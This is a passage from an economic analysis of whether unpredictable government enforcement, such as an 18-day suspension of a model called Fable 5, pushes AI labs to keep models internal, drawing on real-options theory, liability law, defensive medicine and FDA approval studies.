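The option to wait can be worth a lot. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found in simulations that it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. The standard book on the subject is Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck's 1990 paper concludes that governments may encourage investment more through stability and credibility than through tax incentives. For AI, this suggests that a believable statement of what will trigger a ban could encourage releases more than lower fines would.

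However, a lab can reverse a release more easily than a firm can reverse the building of a factory, provided the model runs on the lab's own computers. Suppose a lab whose model is banned can go back to internal use worth 54. Releasing now then yields 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 54 = 90.8, which is more than the 82.8 from waiting. The argument for waiting is stronger for a model with open weights, because its release is permanent.

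A short suspension weakens case (b) for a similar reason. If a ban costs the lab only 10, releasing now is worth 98. If the loss is 40, even a lab that knew the ban was coming would do equally well releasing the model or keeping it internal, so advance warning would have no value. With a 20% chance of a ban, waiting is better only if the loss exceeds 86. The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 probably cost Anthropic much less than that share of the model's value, unless many customers left for good.

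The lab also has to consider how long the next ban might last. During the suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the chance of Anthropic pricing its share offering by 21 May 2027 had fallen from about 88% to about 78%. It attributed the longest delays to scenarios in which the standoff hardened. A small chance of a very long ban could matter more to other labs than how long the actual ban lasted.

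David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) in June that the government's approach would have a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. He also expected Anthropic and the administration to settle within 48 hours and then fall out again six weeks later. That second prediction weakens the first, because each short ban does a lab fairly little harm, and a lab that waits for one to end can't be sure of avoiding the next.

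Bernanke argues that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon "does not affect the investment decision", while uncertainty that does shrink delays investment. In his example, energy exporters form a cartel and nobody knows whether it will last. Investment in importing countries falls until this becomes clear, then recovers. A surprising enforcement action might likewise lead labs to delay several models and then release them close together. Even in case (b), the lab eventually releases its model four times in five.

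How much a lab learns from one event depends on how much it has already seen. Bernanke represents an investor's beliefs as an urn of black and white marbles, to which each new event adds one. Suppose a lab's urn holds five marbles, and the one black marble represents a ban. The lab then puts the chance of a ban at 20%, and one more ban raises that to two in six, or 33%. If the urn held ten black marbles in fifty, the lab would start from the same 20%, but one more ban would raise it only to about 22%. Labs had seen almost no bans before June, so a single one could change their expectations sharply, and a few uneventful releases could reverse much of the change. Each lab would prefer to let a rival release first and learn from what happens. If they all wait, they learn nothing unless the government publishes its rules or a court decides a case.

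Competition limits how long a developer can wait, because, as Pindyck notes, a firm may have to invest quickly to get ahead of its rivals. In case (b), waiting is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 13% of the profit that follows. A new model's best margins are short-lived, so even a delay of several weeks could cost more than that.

### Will a lab take more care or give up the release?

Labs can also respond to uncertain penalties by improving their safeguards. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, set out the mathematics of this choice, having discussed the legal side in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984). In their model, a firm chooses a level of risk x, which brings it a benefit B(x) and costs other people L(x). The firm does not know exactly where a court will draw the line. F(x) is the probability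 that the court will find x too high and make the firm pay the whole of L(x). The firm's expected profit is therefore

B(x) − F(x)L(x).

Taking more care, which means lowering x, helps the firm in two ways: it reduces the harm the firm may have to pay for, and it reduces the chance of having to pay at all. Let x* be the level of risk that is best for society as a whole, and let a prime mark mean the rate at which a quantity rises with x. The firm takes too much care if

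F′(x*)L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*),

and too little if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is the extra chance of liability that comes with a little more risk, multiplied by the whole bill. The right side is the part of the extra harm that the firm expects to escape paying for.

Suppose that a model will cause expected harm of 100 and that the lab has a 50% chance of having to pay for it, so its expected bill is 50. A new safeguard would reduce the harm to 96. Society should be willing to spend up to 4 on it. What the lab is willing to spend depends on how far the safeguard lowers its chance of liability:

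- If the chance falls to 47%, the expected bill falls to 45.12, and the lab will spend up to 4.88.
- If it falls only to 49%, the expected bill is 47.04, and the lab will spend up to 2.96.
- If it stays at 50%, the expected bill is 48, and the lab will spend up to 2.

In economics, penalties over-deter when they lead people to take excessive precautions or give up worthwhile activities, and under-deter when they leave people taking too little care or too much risk. Calfee and Craswell show that either can happen even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Much depends on the penalty for a slight violation. If a firm that just misses the standard pays for all the harm, it may exceed the standard to be safe. If it pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allowed, a firm that cares only about average outcomes takes too little care. A ban is closer to the first kind of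 penalty, because the lab may lose a whole product for narrowly missing the standard.

The last item in the list matters most for secrecy. If penalties don't depend on how careful a lab is, safeguards don't protect it from them, and the main way left to reduce its exposure is to release less. Predictable standards would instead encourage care. But technical safeguards aren't the only way a lab can lower its odds of being penalized. If officials care about cooperation, giving government testers early access might do more to prevent a ban than building a better classifier.

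*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take due care pay nothing for accidents, so the rule gives them no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they also consider whether a trip is worth taking. A clear safety standard for AI would resemble the negligence rule, because a lab that met it could release as many models as it liked. A penalty that may fall on careful labs too gives them a reason to release fewer. Strict liability reduces driving efficiently because drivers pay for exactly the harm they cause. An erratic penalty isn't tied to harm in this way, so it may deter the release of a harmless model as easily as a dangerous one.

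A later paper, *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, separates several kinds of uncertainty. More uncertainty hurts firms if worse violations are more likely to attract enforcement or bring heavier penalties. According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), this is because a firm that complies by a wide margin gains nothing over one that barely complies, while a serious violator fares worse than a slight one. But firms are indifferent to uncertainty about penalties when it comes from legally irrelevant factors. If officials' mood makes a penalty sometimes heavier and sometimes lighter without changing the average, a lab that cares only about averages should not respond to that uncertainty.

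The paper also finds that such firms can benefit from legal uncertainty if they act only after a cautious regulator approves. Approval before release can also shorten the wait. If government testers could settle the question in case (b) with a loss of 5% instead of 10%, waiting would be worth 0.95 × 92 = 87.4, and the lab would probably release after a short delay. But the approval has to be reliable. Anthropic says officials approved Fable 5 three days before the ban, and an approval that the government may disregard leaves a lab closer to case (c).

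### Who would bear the loss?

Case (d) comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they cannot pay more than they have. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, since it would never pay for most of them. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

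This effect should be strongest for small AI companies, because their assets cap what they can pay. The largest labs can pay most fines. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so its assets would limit its liability only in a very large catastrophe. Unpredictable fines may therefore make the richest labs more cautious while having little effect on start-ups with few assets. A suspension differs from a fine because the government can take a product off the market however little money the company has.

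Risk aversion works in the opposite direction to limited liability. It can be represented by scoring each outcome by its square root, so that a loss lowers the score more than an equal gain raises it. Suppose that release is worth 100 but carries a 30% chance of losing everything, and that waiting reveals nothing. The average outcome is 70, which is better than the 60 from internal use. But the risk-averse lab's score is 0.7 × 10 = 7, the same as for a certain 49, so it keeps the model inside. It would have released under a known charge of 30, which leaves a certain 70. Here unpredictability alone causes the lab to withhold the model, possibly permanently. Risk aversion has to be fairly strong for this to happen. If the chance of loss is 20%, release is worth the same to this lab as a certain 64, so it would rather release than keep the model inside permanently. Calfee and Craswell likewise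 find that risk aversion strengthens the incentive to take too much care.

Shareholders can limit their losses from a ban on one company by owning shares in many, but the company's managers usually cannot. Suppose release is worth 40 more to a lab than internal use but has an expected penalty of 20. The lab gains 20 on average from release, and an executive who owns 1% of it gains 0.2. If release also carries a 20% chance that the executive loses 2 through dismissal or prosecution, the expected personal loss is 0.4, and the executive will prefer to keep the model internal. A personal threat can therefore prevent a release even if it is small compared with the company's profits. The June directive threatened criminal as well as civil penalties, which could make managers more cautious than their shareholders would like. But an executive whose bonus depends on sales, or who expects to leave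 before any penalty arrives, may release a model too readily.

### When does the theory predict withholding?

| | Withholding is more likely if | Release is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in penalties | Penalties fall mainly on released models | Penalties reach internal use as well |
| Gain from selling | Internal use is worth nearly as much as release | Sales bring in much more than internal use |
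| Information | The lab will soon learn whether a penalty is coming | Waiting teaches it nothing |
| Cost of delay | Rivals are far behind | Rivals will soon catch up |
| Reversibility | A penalty destroys most of the model's value | A ban is short, or the lab can return to internal use |
| Effect of care | Safeguards do not lower the odds of a penalty | Safeguards or early testing lower them substantially |
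| Who pays | Managers dislike risk or face personal penalties | The lab cannot pay the full penalty |

These conditions can favour opposite decisions for the same lab. Arbitrary enforcement makes safeguards less useful for avoiding penalties, which favours withholding a model, but it also means the lab learns less by waiting, which favours release. The decision then depends largely on how much the decision-makers dislike risk.

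How long a lab delays release also depends on its reason for waiting. A lab that is waiting for information should release its model soon after favourable news, such as a published standard that the model meets. A lab whose managers fear even a small chance of a ban may keep its model internal for as long as that chance remains.

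## What does defensive medicine show about fear of erratic penalties?

Defensive medicine is care that departs from sound practice mainly because the doctor fears a malpractice suit, in which a patient claims compensation for negligent treatment. In assurance behaviour, doctors provide more care than the patient needs, such as extra scans. In avoidance behaviour, they refuse risky patients or stop performing risky procedures. Some papers, such as *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation*, call these positive and negative defensive medicine, respectively.

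For an AI lab, assurance would mean extra testing and stronger safeguards, and avoidance would mean keeping a model from the public. The claim about secrecy requires labs to respond with avoidance. Labs have faced too few penalties for anyone to measure which response is more common. But economists have studied doctors for decades, and because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times, they can compare doctors who face different legal risks.

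Anupam Jena and colleagues analysed 14 years of one large insurer's records. They estimated that more than 75% of doctors in low-risk specialties, and 99% in high-risk ones, would face a malpractice claim during their careers (reported in Carollo, 2011).

### What doctors report

The best-known survey was done in Pennsylvania in 2003, during an insurance crisis. Several insurers had left the state, and the largest one remaining had raised the price of a general surgeon's standard policy from $33,684 to $72,518 in three years, according to HealthDay's *Doctors' Legal Woes Changing U.S. Health Care*. David Studdert and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 1,333 doctors in the six specialties that paid most for insurance, according to AuntMinnie's *JAMA study defensive medicine fuels unneeded imaging exams* (2005).

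Of the 824 physicians who replied, 93% said they practised defensive medicine and 92% reported assurance behaviour, according to the abstract reprinted in KevinMD's *Over 90 percent of physicians admit to practicing defensive medicine* (2005). Avoidance was less common, but 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by dropping procedures prone to complications.

These doctors worked in the riskiest specialties of one state at a bad time. Public Citizen, a campaign group, also stressed that doctors' defensive habits had no link to their own experience of lawsuits, and suggested "collective anxiety" as the cause.

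Other surveys give different rates of avoidance. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* (Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues, 2012) found that 60% of 889 specialists reported defensive medicine, but only 7% had stopped practising or dropped high-risk procedures. The American Medical Association (AMA) asked 4,846 doctors what they had changed to reduce their insurance costs. In states the AMA considered in a malpractice crisis, 21.6% had stopped offering certain services, compared with 15.9% elsewhere, according to Ophthalmology Management's *stat tracker*. At face value, the crisis accounts for the difference of about 6 percentage points.

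Recent papers still report high rates of defensive medicine. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices* (2026), a survey of emergency doctors in Türkiye, cites Zheng and colleagues' review estimate that about three-quarters of doctors worldwide practise it. In *Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine* (2026), about 95% of 210 doctors reported at least one kind of assurance. But the most common kind, at 89%, was explaining procedures in more detail, which many patients would welcome. Only 44% ordered extra tests for legal protection, while 57% avoided treatments with high complication rates.

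### Do doctors order fewer tests when the legal threat falls?

If fear of lawsuits causes unnecessary care, doctors should provide less of it when patients find it harder to sue. Kessler and McClellan tested this in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), using data on elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states with reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability, such as caps on damages, medical spending was 5 to 9% lower, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

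That result has not held up well. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman re-examined the caps of the 1980s and summarised their findings in the Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*. They found a similar drop in spending when they used control variables like Kessler and McClellan's, but it shrank to almost nothing when they added more controls. They also studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. Hospital spending on patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, did not change significantly. Spending directed by physicians rose by 4 to 5%, the opposite of what would be expected if caps reduced defensive medicine.

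The clearest evidence of an effect comes from the US military. Active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their dependents can, and anyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, then subtracted the corresponding difference for patients who could sue in either place. They also used base hospital closures, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

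Under both methods, patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care. The NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) also reports that these patients had 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse health. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, and active-duty patients are healthier than the general population, so the effect outside the military could be larger or smaller.

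Emergency doctors hardly responded to a similar change. In the mid-2000s, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina raised the standard for suits over emergency care to gross negligence. According to UCLA Health's *Laws that protect physicians from malpractice lawsuits may not change the way*, patients then had to prove that a doctor had consciously disregarded the need for reasonable care, knowing that serious injury was likely. Lawyers in the three states called this "virtual immunity".

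*The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared these states with ten neighbours. It used records of 3.9 million visits to 1,166 hospitals between 1997 and 2011, according to MDedge's *Practice Economics*. The reforms did not reduce CT and MRI scans or hospital admissions in any of the three states. Charges per visit fell only in Georgia, by 3.6%.

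The military and emergency results are hard to fully reconcile. Emergency doctors may have kept their old habits, or doubted that the new law would protect them, since patients could still sue. Neither study supports a very large effect, and both mainly measure assurance. A lab that reacted like these doctors would run some unnecessary tests before a release, but it would still release the model.

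### Do doctors give up risky work?

Spending totals are a poor guide to avoidance, because changes in the two kinds of defensive medicine can offset each other. If a legal reform leads doctors to order fewer needless scans but perform more risky operations, total spending may not change. Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black therefore looked at particular procedures after states adopted damage caps in the 2000s, in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine*. Rates of the main imaging tests rose, while rates of heart procedures such as stenting and bypass surgery did not rise and probably fell. If fear of lawsuits had been keeping doctors from these heart procedures, they should have performed more of them once the caps were in place.

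Doctors can also avoid liability by leaving a state. Campaigners for the 2003 Texas reforms claimed that doctors were fleeing the state and, after the reforms, that they were rushing back. Hyman, Silver and colleagues (2015), in *Does tort reform affect physician supply?*, found no evidence for either claim.

The reforms were large enough to test the idea. In a 2012 draft of the same paper, Hyman and colleagues calculated that large paid claims per resident fell by 61% between 2003 and 2009, and that the average payout on them fell by 45%. Total payouts therefore fell by more than 75%. Yet the number of doctors treating patients grew no faster after 2003 than before, when it had risen steadily even while insurance premiums more than doubled. In 2011 Texas had about 7 fewer such doctors per 100,000 residents than it would have had if the earlier trend had continued. Hyman and colleagues do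 not blame the reforms for the shortfall, and suspect that the economy and the number of insured patients matter more.

The campaigners had relied on the number of new medical licences, which did rise. But that count includes doctors who would have come anyway, some who moved from Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina, and researchers who treat no patients. It also leaves out doctors who quit. The share of Texas doctors leaving patient care peaked at 6.9% in 2005, two years after the reforms.

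In *Damage Caps and the Labor Supply of Physicians*, Paik, Black and Hyman extended the test to all nine states with new caps. They found no increase in the number of doctors overall, in rural areas or in high-risk specialties, except possibly among plastic surgeons. Their estimates were precise enough to make a large undetected effect unlikely.

Some studies of earlier periods do find avoidance among particular groups. *Does Malpractice Liability Keep the Doctor Away?* (Matsa 2007) used county records from 1970 to 2000 and found that damage caps did not affect the supply of doctors for the average resident, but raised the number of specialists in the most rural areas by 10 to 12%. Matsa's likely explanation is that rural doctors bear more litigation costs that insurance does not cover, and that demand for their services is more sensitive to price. Hyman and colleagues also describe Dranove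 and Gron's study of an insurance crisis in Florida, which found that neurosurgeons cut back on brain surgery when premiums rose, while obstetricians did not change their practice.

A few groups of specialists seem to have given up some risky work, but doctors in general did not leave. Matsa's explanation matters for AI because insurance is unlikely to replace the revenue a lab loses when its model is banned. In this respect, such a lab may resemble an exposed rural specialist more than the average doctor.

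### Births and the direction of the effect

Lower liability can lead doctors to do more, if the risky treatment also pays better. A caesarean section in the United States earns roughly double the fee for a normal delivery, according to Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*. It is also surgery, with its own risks to mother and child. In their model, a doctor's payoff from a delivery is

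B − Hα,

where B is the benefit to the doctor, including fees and the effort saved by taking less care, α is the chance of an error, and H is the expected liability if an error happens. A cap on damages lowers H, so the doctor takes less care. The doctor also performs more caesareans in borderline cases, provided they carry a higher risk of error than normal deliveries.

Reforming the "deep pockets" rule should have the opposite effect. Under the traditional rule, a patient could collect all the damages from any defendant who shared the blame, however small the share. Many states changed the rule so that only a defendant with at least half the blame could owe the full amount. In Currie and MacLeod's analysis, this change ties a doctor's liability more closely to the doctor's own mistakes, which makes taking care more worthwhile.

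American birth records from 1989 to 2001 fit the model. Caps on damages for pain and suffering raised caesareans by about 5%, while reform of the deep pockets rule lowered them by about 7%. Complications a doctor might prevent rose by 6% under the caps and fell by 13% under the deep pockets reform. Those a doctor could not prevent, such as a breech birth, did not change, which makes it more likely that doctors' behaviour caused the other changes.

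These reforms changed the size of a penalty or who paid it. Bertoli and Grembi (2019), in *Malpractice risk and medical treatment selection*, studied a change in how predictable the penalty was. Some Italian court districts adopted schedules that set out the compensation for each injury. Bertoli and Grembi compared hospitals in those districts with hospitals in the other districts, before and after the change. As compensation became more certain, the caesarean rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, with no significant effect on the secondary health outcomes of mothers or newborns.

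This is the medical result that best supports the claim about secrecy. Uncertainty about damages had apparently deterred doctors from a risky, well-paid procedure, much as uncertainty about enforcement might deter a lab from a release. However, Bertoli and Grembi found that the rise in caesareans came from hospitals with lower quality, less efficient courts, lower expected damages and higher payments for the procedure. Money and weak legal pressure therefore probably contributed too. If the new schedules also lowered average damages in some districts, that could also explain part of the rise.

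*Does Experience Rating Improve Obstetric Practices?* (2015), another Italian study, found the same pattern in reverse. When insurers began to base premiums on past claims, which increased the pressure from malpractice suits, the probability of a caesarean fell by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. It found no sign that hospitals achieved this by turning difficult patients away. Doctors still delivered the babies but used a less risky method more often. A lab could similarly release a weaker model, or one with tighter safeguards, which would leave outsiders with more access than complete withdrawal.

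### Fear that barely tracks the risk

Doctors' fear of lawsuits depends little on how likely lawsuits are. *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms* (Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues, 2010) compared survey answers from doctors across the United States with insurance premiums and paid claims in their states. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that doctors in the riskiest states scored only 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale of concern than doctors in the safest states, although their actual risk was more than three times as high.

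David Katz, one of the researchers, thought doctors might be reacting to a process they considered "unfair and arbitrary" more than to their chance of being sued. This would support the idea that erratic penalties cause more fear than predictable ones of the same average size. But Katz also suggested that most doctors lack the information to judge their risk. Carrier and colleagues mention a third possibility, that people tend to overestimate the risk of frightening events. The survey did not separate these explanations.

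A later study by Carrier and other researchers found that doctors who were more afraid of lawsuits ordered more tests, but that the legal risk in their state had no consistent relationship with the care they gave, according to Insurance Journal's *Doctors’ Fear of Lawsuits Trumps State Malpractice Tort Reforms* (2013). *Malpractice Claim Fears and the Costs of Treating Medicare Patients* likewise reports higher spending on patients of more fearful doctors. These are correlations, and an anxious doctor might order extra tests even if nobody could sue. If fear of lawsuits does change behaviour here, it leads to assurance, in the form of extra tests.

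Doctors may respond more to changes in the legal standard of care than to changes in damages. Frakes and Jena point out that courts largely judge doctors by the customs of their profession. A damage cap lowers the cost of falling short of those customs but leaves the customs in place. In earlier work, published in 2013, Frakes studied states that replaced local custom with a national standard for judging doctors. Local patterns of treatment then moved closer to those in the rest of the country.

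*The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access to Physician* found a similar convergence in the mix of doctors. After the switch, regions with relatively few surgical specialists gained some, although their total number of doctors did not change, and regions that already had many did not lose them. A published standard may also matter more to labs than the size of a fine, as Pindyck's work on investment suggests too. Labs can't fall back on established custom as doctors can, because their industry has had little time to develop any.

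### Why surveys exceed measured effects

The gap between 93% of doctors and 5% of spending arises partly because the first figure counts doctors and the second measures money. Suppose 93 of every 100 doctors order one unnecessary test for every twenty necessary ones, and the other seven order no unnecessary ones. In a survey, 93% of doctors would report practising defensive medicine, but the total number of tests would be less than 5% higher. In the review *Defensive Medicine* (2019), the emergency physician Eric Katz puts the likely cost at about 2.8% of American health spending.

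Mixed motives widen the gap, because a doctor who names lawsuits as the reason for a scan may still order it after the threat has gone if it brings in a fee, the patient wants it or colleagues would do the same. Waxman said in RAND's *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce* (2014) that doctors attribute unnecessary tests strictly to fear of being sued, but "the story is more complicated". Doctors also have an interest in blaming lawsuits, since they lobby for limits on them by arguing that limits would reduce defensive medicine.

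The measured effects could understate the role of fear, though. If a reform lowers the risk of a suit but leaves doctors almost as frightened as before, fear may keep driving their behaviour and little will change. The emergency-care results show that a legal reform had little effect, but they don't rule out an effect of fear. The Frakes and Gruber comparison is less open to this objection because the patients had no right to sue at all, and the difference in spending was still modest.

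### How far do labs resemble doctors?

Insurance protects doctors from most of the financial cost of a suit. Currie and MacLeod report that claims seldom exceed a doctor's coverage, and that American insurers generally set premiums by specialty and area rather than the doctor's own record. Doctors can also pass premiums on through higher prices. They still face stress and lost time, and their reputation can suffer because any payment made on their behalf goes into a national database that hospitals can search. A lab has more to lose financially from a ban, so it might react more strongly than doctors do.

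Doctors are also often paid for the extra care that protects them. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Why Do So Many Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* reports that doctors who spent more in one year were much less likely to be sued the next. So assurance can both bring in fees and reduce legal risk, which makes avoidance less attractive. Labs, by contrast, pay for extra testing themselves and lose sales during it. They also can't be sure the testing will protect them, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

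The largest difference is that doctors cannot treat patients in secret, whereas a lab can withhold a model from the public and still benefit from using it internally. A surgeon who refuses a risky operation loses the fee, although a busy surgeon can fill the time with a safer patient. A lab may therefore lose much less by withholding a model than a doctor loses by refusing a patient, so the weak evidence of avoidance in medicine does not rule out a stronger response from labs.

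Doctors have far more experience with malpractice suits than AI labs have with enforcement, but they remain very afraid of being sued even in states where suits are relatively rare. Labs have only a few enforcement actions to learn from, so they might misjudge their risk even more badly, in either direction. If labs react as doctors do, the government could lift a ban or reduce its penalties without making them much less afraid.

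## What do drug and device approvals show about delay under unclear rules?

Drug and device makers, like AI labs, must decide whether to release new products, but unlike most labs, they usually need a regulator's approval first. Approval rules apply before release, while the claim about secrecy concerns enforcement afterward. Approval records can therefore show how unclear requirements delay a launch, but they provide little evidence of how companies respond to surprise penalties. Lawsuits over medical devices are a closer match because they follow a product's release.

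### The drug lag

Drug lag occurs when a country's approval rules make a medicine reach patients there later than in another country. The idea became prominent in the dispute over the 1962 amendments to American drug law, which Congress passed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. Companies already had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe. The amendments also required them to prove that it worked, and stopped applications from taking effect automatically if the FDA didn't object in time. Approval became stricter and its timing less predictable at the same time, so it is hard to say which change delayed drugs more.

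Companies introduced more than 40 new compounds a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman modeled what would have happened without the amendments, using the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size. His model predicted that the number would have stayed near its old level.

Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962, that thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law, and that chemists may have already made the easier discoveries. Peltzman's count also gave a useless compound the same weight as a major advance. Henry Grabowski and colleagues later found that research productivity had fallen in Britain too, though less steeply than in the United States. The amendments therefore probably caused only part of the American decline.

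Also in 1973, William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the two countries directly. Among drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971 in the fields he studied, roughly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. For most of that period, British companies submitted new drugs to a safety committee that had no legal powers but whose advice they had agreed to follow.

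The FDA later caught up with foreign regulators and then overtook them. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying the FDA fees, which it used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications within fixed periods, at first six months for urgent drugs and twelve for others. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2010 the median first review took 303 days at the FDA, 352 in Canada and 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Their update for 2011 to 2015 again found that the FDA was faster than the European agency.

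Companies still had to prove that their drugs worked, so strict standards are compatible with quick decisions. The deadlines weren't the only reason decisions were quicker, though, because the FDA also had more staff.

Fees and targets did less to speed up reviews of devices. Congress introduced them in 2002 in exchange for a promise of faster decisions, according to the Mercatus Center's *Effects of the Medical Device User Fee and Modernization Act on FDA*. Senator Mike Enzi, citing a study for an industry group, later told a U.S. Senate hearing that reviews of high-risk devices had become 75% longer in four years. RAPS's *FDA Approving New High-Risk Devices at Fastest Pace* reports another industry estimate, that U.S. approval of most such devices trailed European approval by an average of 46.3 months between 2008 and 2012. Different standards explain some of that gap. American regulators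 required devices to be safe and effective, while European regulators required only safety, according to Penn LDI's *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*.

Deadlines can also lead to rushed decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that FDA drug approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimate is imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and FDA staff disputed the data behind it. Stern, Kramer and colleagues (2017), in *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices*, found that high-risk heart devices with shorter reviews were more likely to have reports of adverse events, a correlation that is consistent with the drug finding.

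### Why does the first device of its kind wait longer?

The drug lag reflects a mix of strict requirements, slow offices and unclear rules. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern tried to isolate the effect of unclear rules by studying medical devices. Drug makers generally know that they will need three phases of trials, but devices such as pacemakers and breast implants differ too much for the FDA to write one detailed trial plan for them all. The agency often decides what evidence it needs only after a company has applied.

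An early version of the study, in Stern's dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (2014), describes an extreme case. In 2002 Acorn Cardiovascular believed its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

Stern analysed 847 high-risk devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007 and the FDA later approved. The FDA sorts devices into narrow groups called product codes, such as drug-eluting stents, the coated metal tubes that hold arteries open. In Stern's model, the time to approval is

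T = f(X) + U,

where X covers known influences, such as the company's experience and whether the device qualified for a faster review. U is the extra delay from uncertainty. It averages D months for the earliest devices in a product code and zero for later ones. The FDA has a reason to hurry the earliest devices, because patients have no good alternative, so pioneers will wait longer than their followers only if D is large enough to outweigh this.

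The first device in a product code took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer to win approval than the first one submitted after the pioneer's approval. When Stern dropped the pioneers from the sample, the order of entry no longer made a significant difference, so the delay fell almost entirely on the pioneers. Among drugs, by contrast, later entrants had slightly longer reviews.

A pioneer had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years before a second device won approval, or 2.8 years for heart devices. A delay of 7.2 months equals 16% of that time for all devices and 21% for heart devices. Stern estimates that tying up capital for that long costs about 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

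The first applicants with a new kind of product might wait longer because reviewers do not understand the technology, or because nobody has settled what an application should contain. Stern used heart devices to separate these explanations. The FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in the 1980s. From 1997 it gave some redesigned versions new product codes, and the first devices in those codes still faced delays, although reviewers already knew how the technology worked. Across eight families of heart devices, being first in a product code added 5.3 to 7.2 months to the wait, while being first in the whole family added no further delay.

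The evidence that novelty does not matter is weaker than it seems, because it comes from only eight families and the margin of error on Stern's main estimate for novelty runs from about 12 months faster to 10 months slower. The delay from a new product code is better established.

Stern then looked at what happened when the FDA published guidance on how it would assess a type of device. It issued guidance for drug-eluting stents in 2008, after five had applied and four had won approval. Stern gives these average approval times, before adjusting for other influences:

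| Type of device | Months before guidance | Months after guidance | Devices studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Other stents for blood vessels | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Ablation catheters | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |

After adjustment, approval times were about 40%, or 6.1 months, shorter for devices that came after the guidance. Only 15 of the 64 devices did, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Reviewers had also gained experience by then, which might have made them faster anyway. But in the wider sample, devices that came after the pioneer didn't get steadily quicker reviews, so experience alone is a less likely explanation.

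The guidance helped even though the FDA says its guidance documents generally create no legally enforceable duties. By analogy, the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models might shorten delays if the administration published it.

Most of the delay Stern measured is time that companies spent waiting for permission. A lab that keeps a model internal for fear of a penalty already has permission to release it but chooses not to. Stern's closest evidence on companies' own choices is that, among makers of heart devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among those that went first with a novel device than among those that followed. Constrained firms may have avoided going first because they could not afford the delay, though small firms may also have fewer novel devices to submit.

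A small company with limited assets may be less afraid of fines, but delay is harder for it to bear because waiting for approval uses up its cash before it earns anything. RAPS's *Report FDA Drug Device Approval Times Improving* describes a survey in which 82% of executives from smaller companies found FDA guidance helpful, compared with 68% of those from large ones.

### A surge of lawsuits over implants

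Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a legal risk that appeared after products were in use. In the 1980s the American company Vitek was the leading maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants had FDA approval, but surgeons began to find them breaking up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic.

Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from these sales. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants were facing lawsuits at the same time. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, citing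 fear of lawsuits as their main reason.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured the effect on other implants. The 2019 draft of Galasso and Luo's paper explains why a supplier might withdraw instead of charging more. Suppose that at price p the share of implant makers willing to buy is 1 − p, and that each sale brings the supplier an expected legal loss of l. Its profit is

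(p − l)(1 − p),

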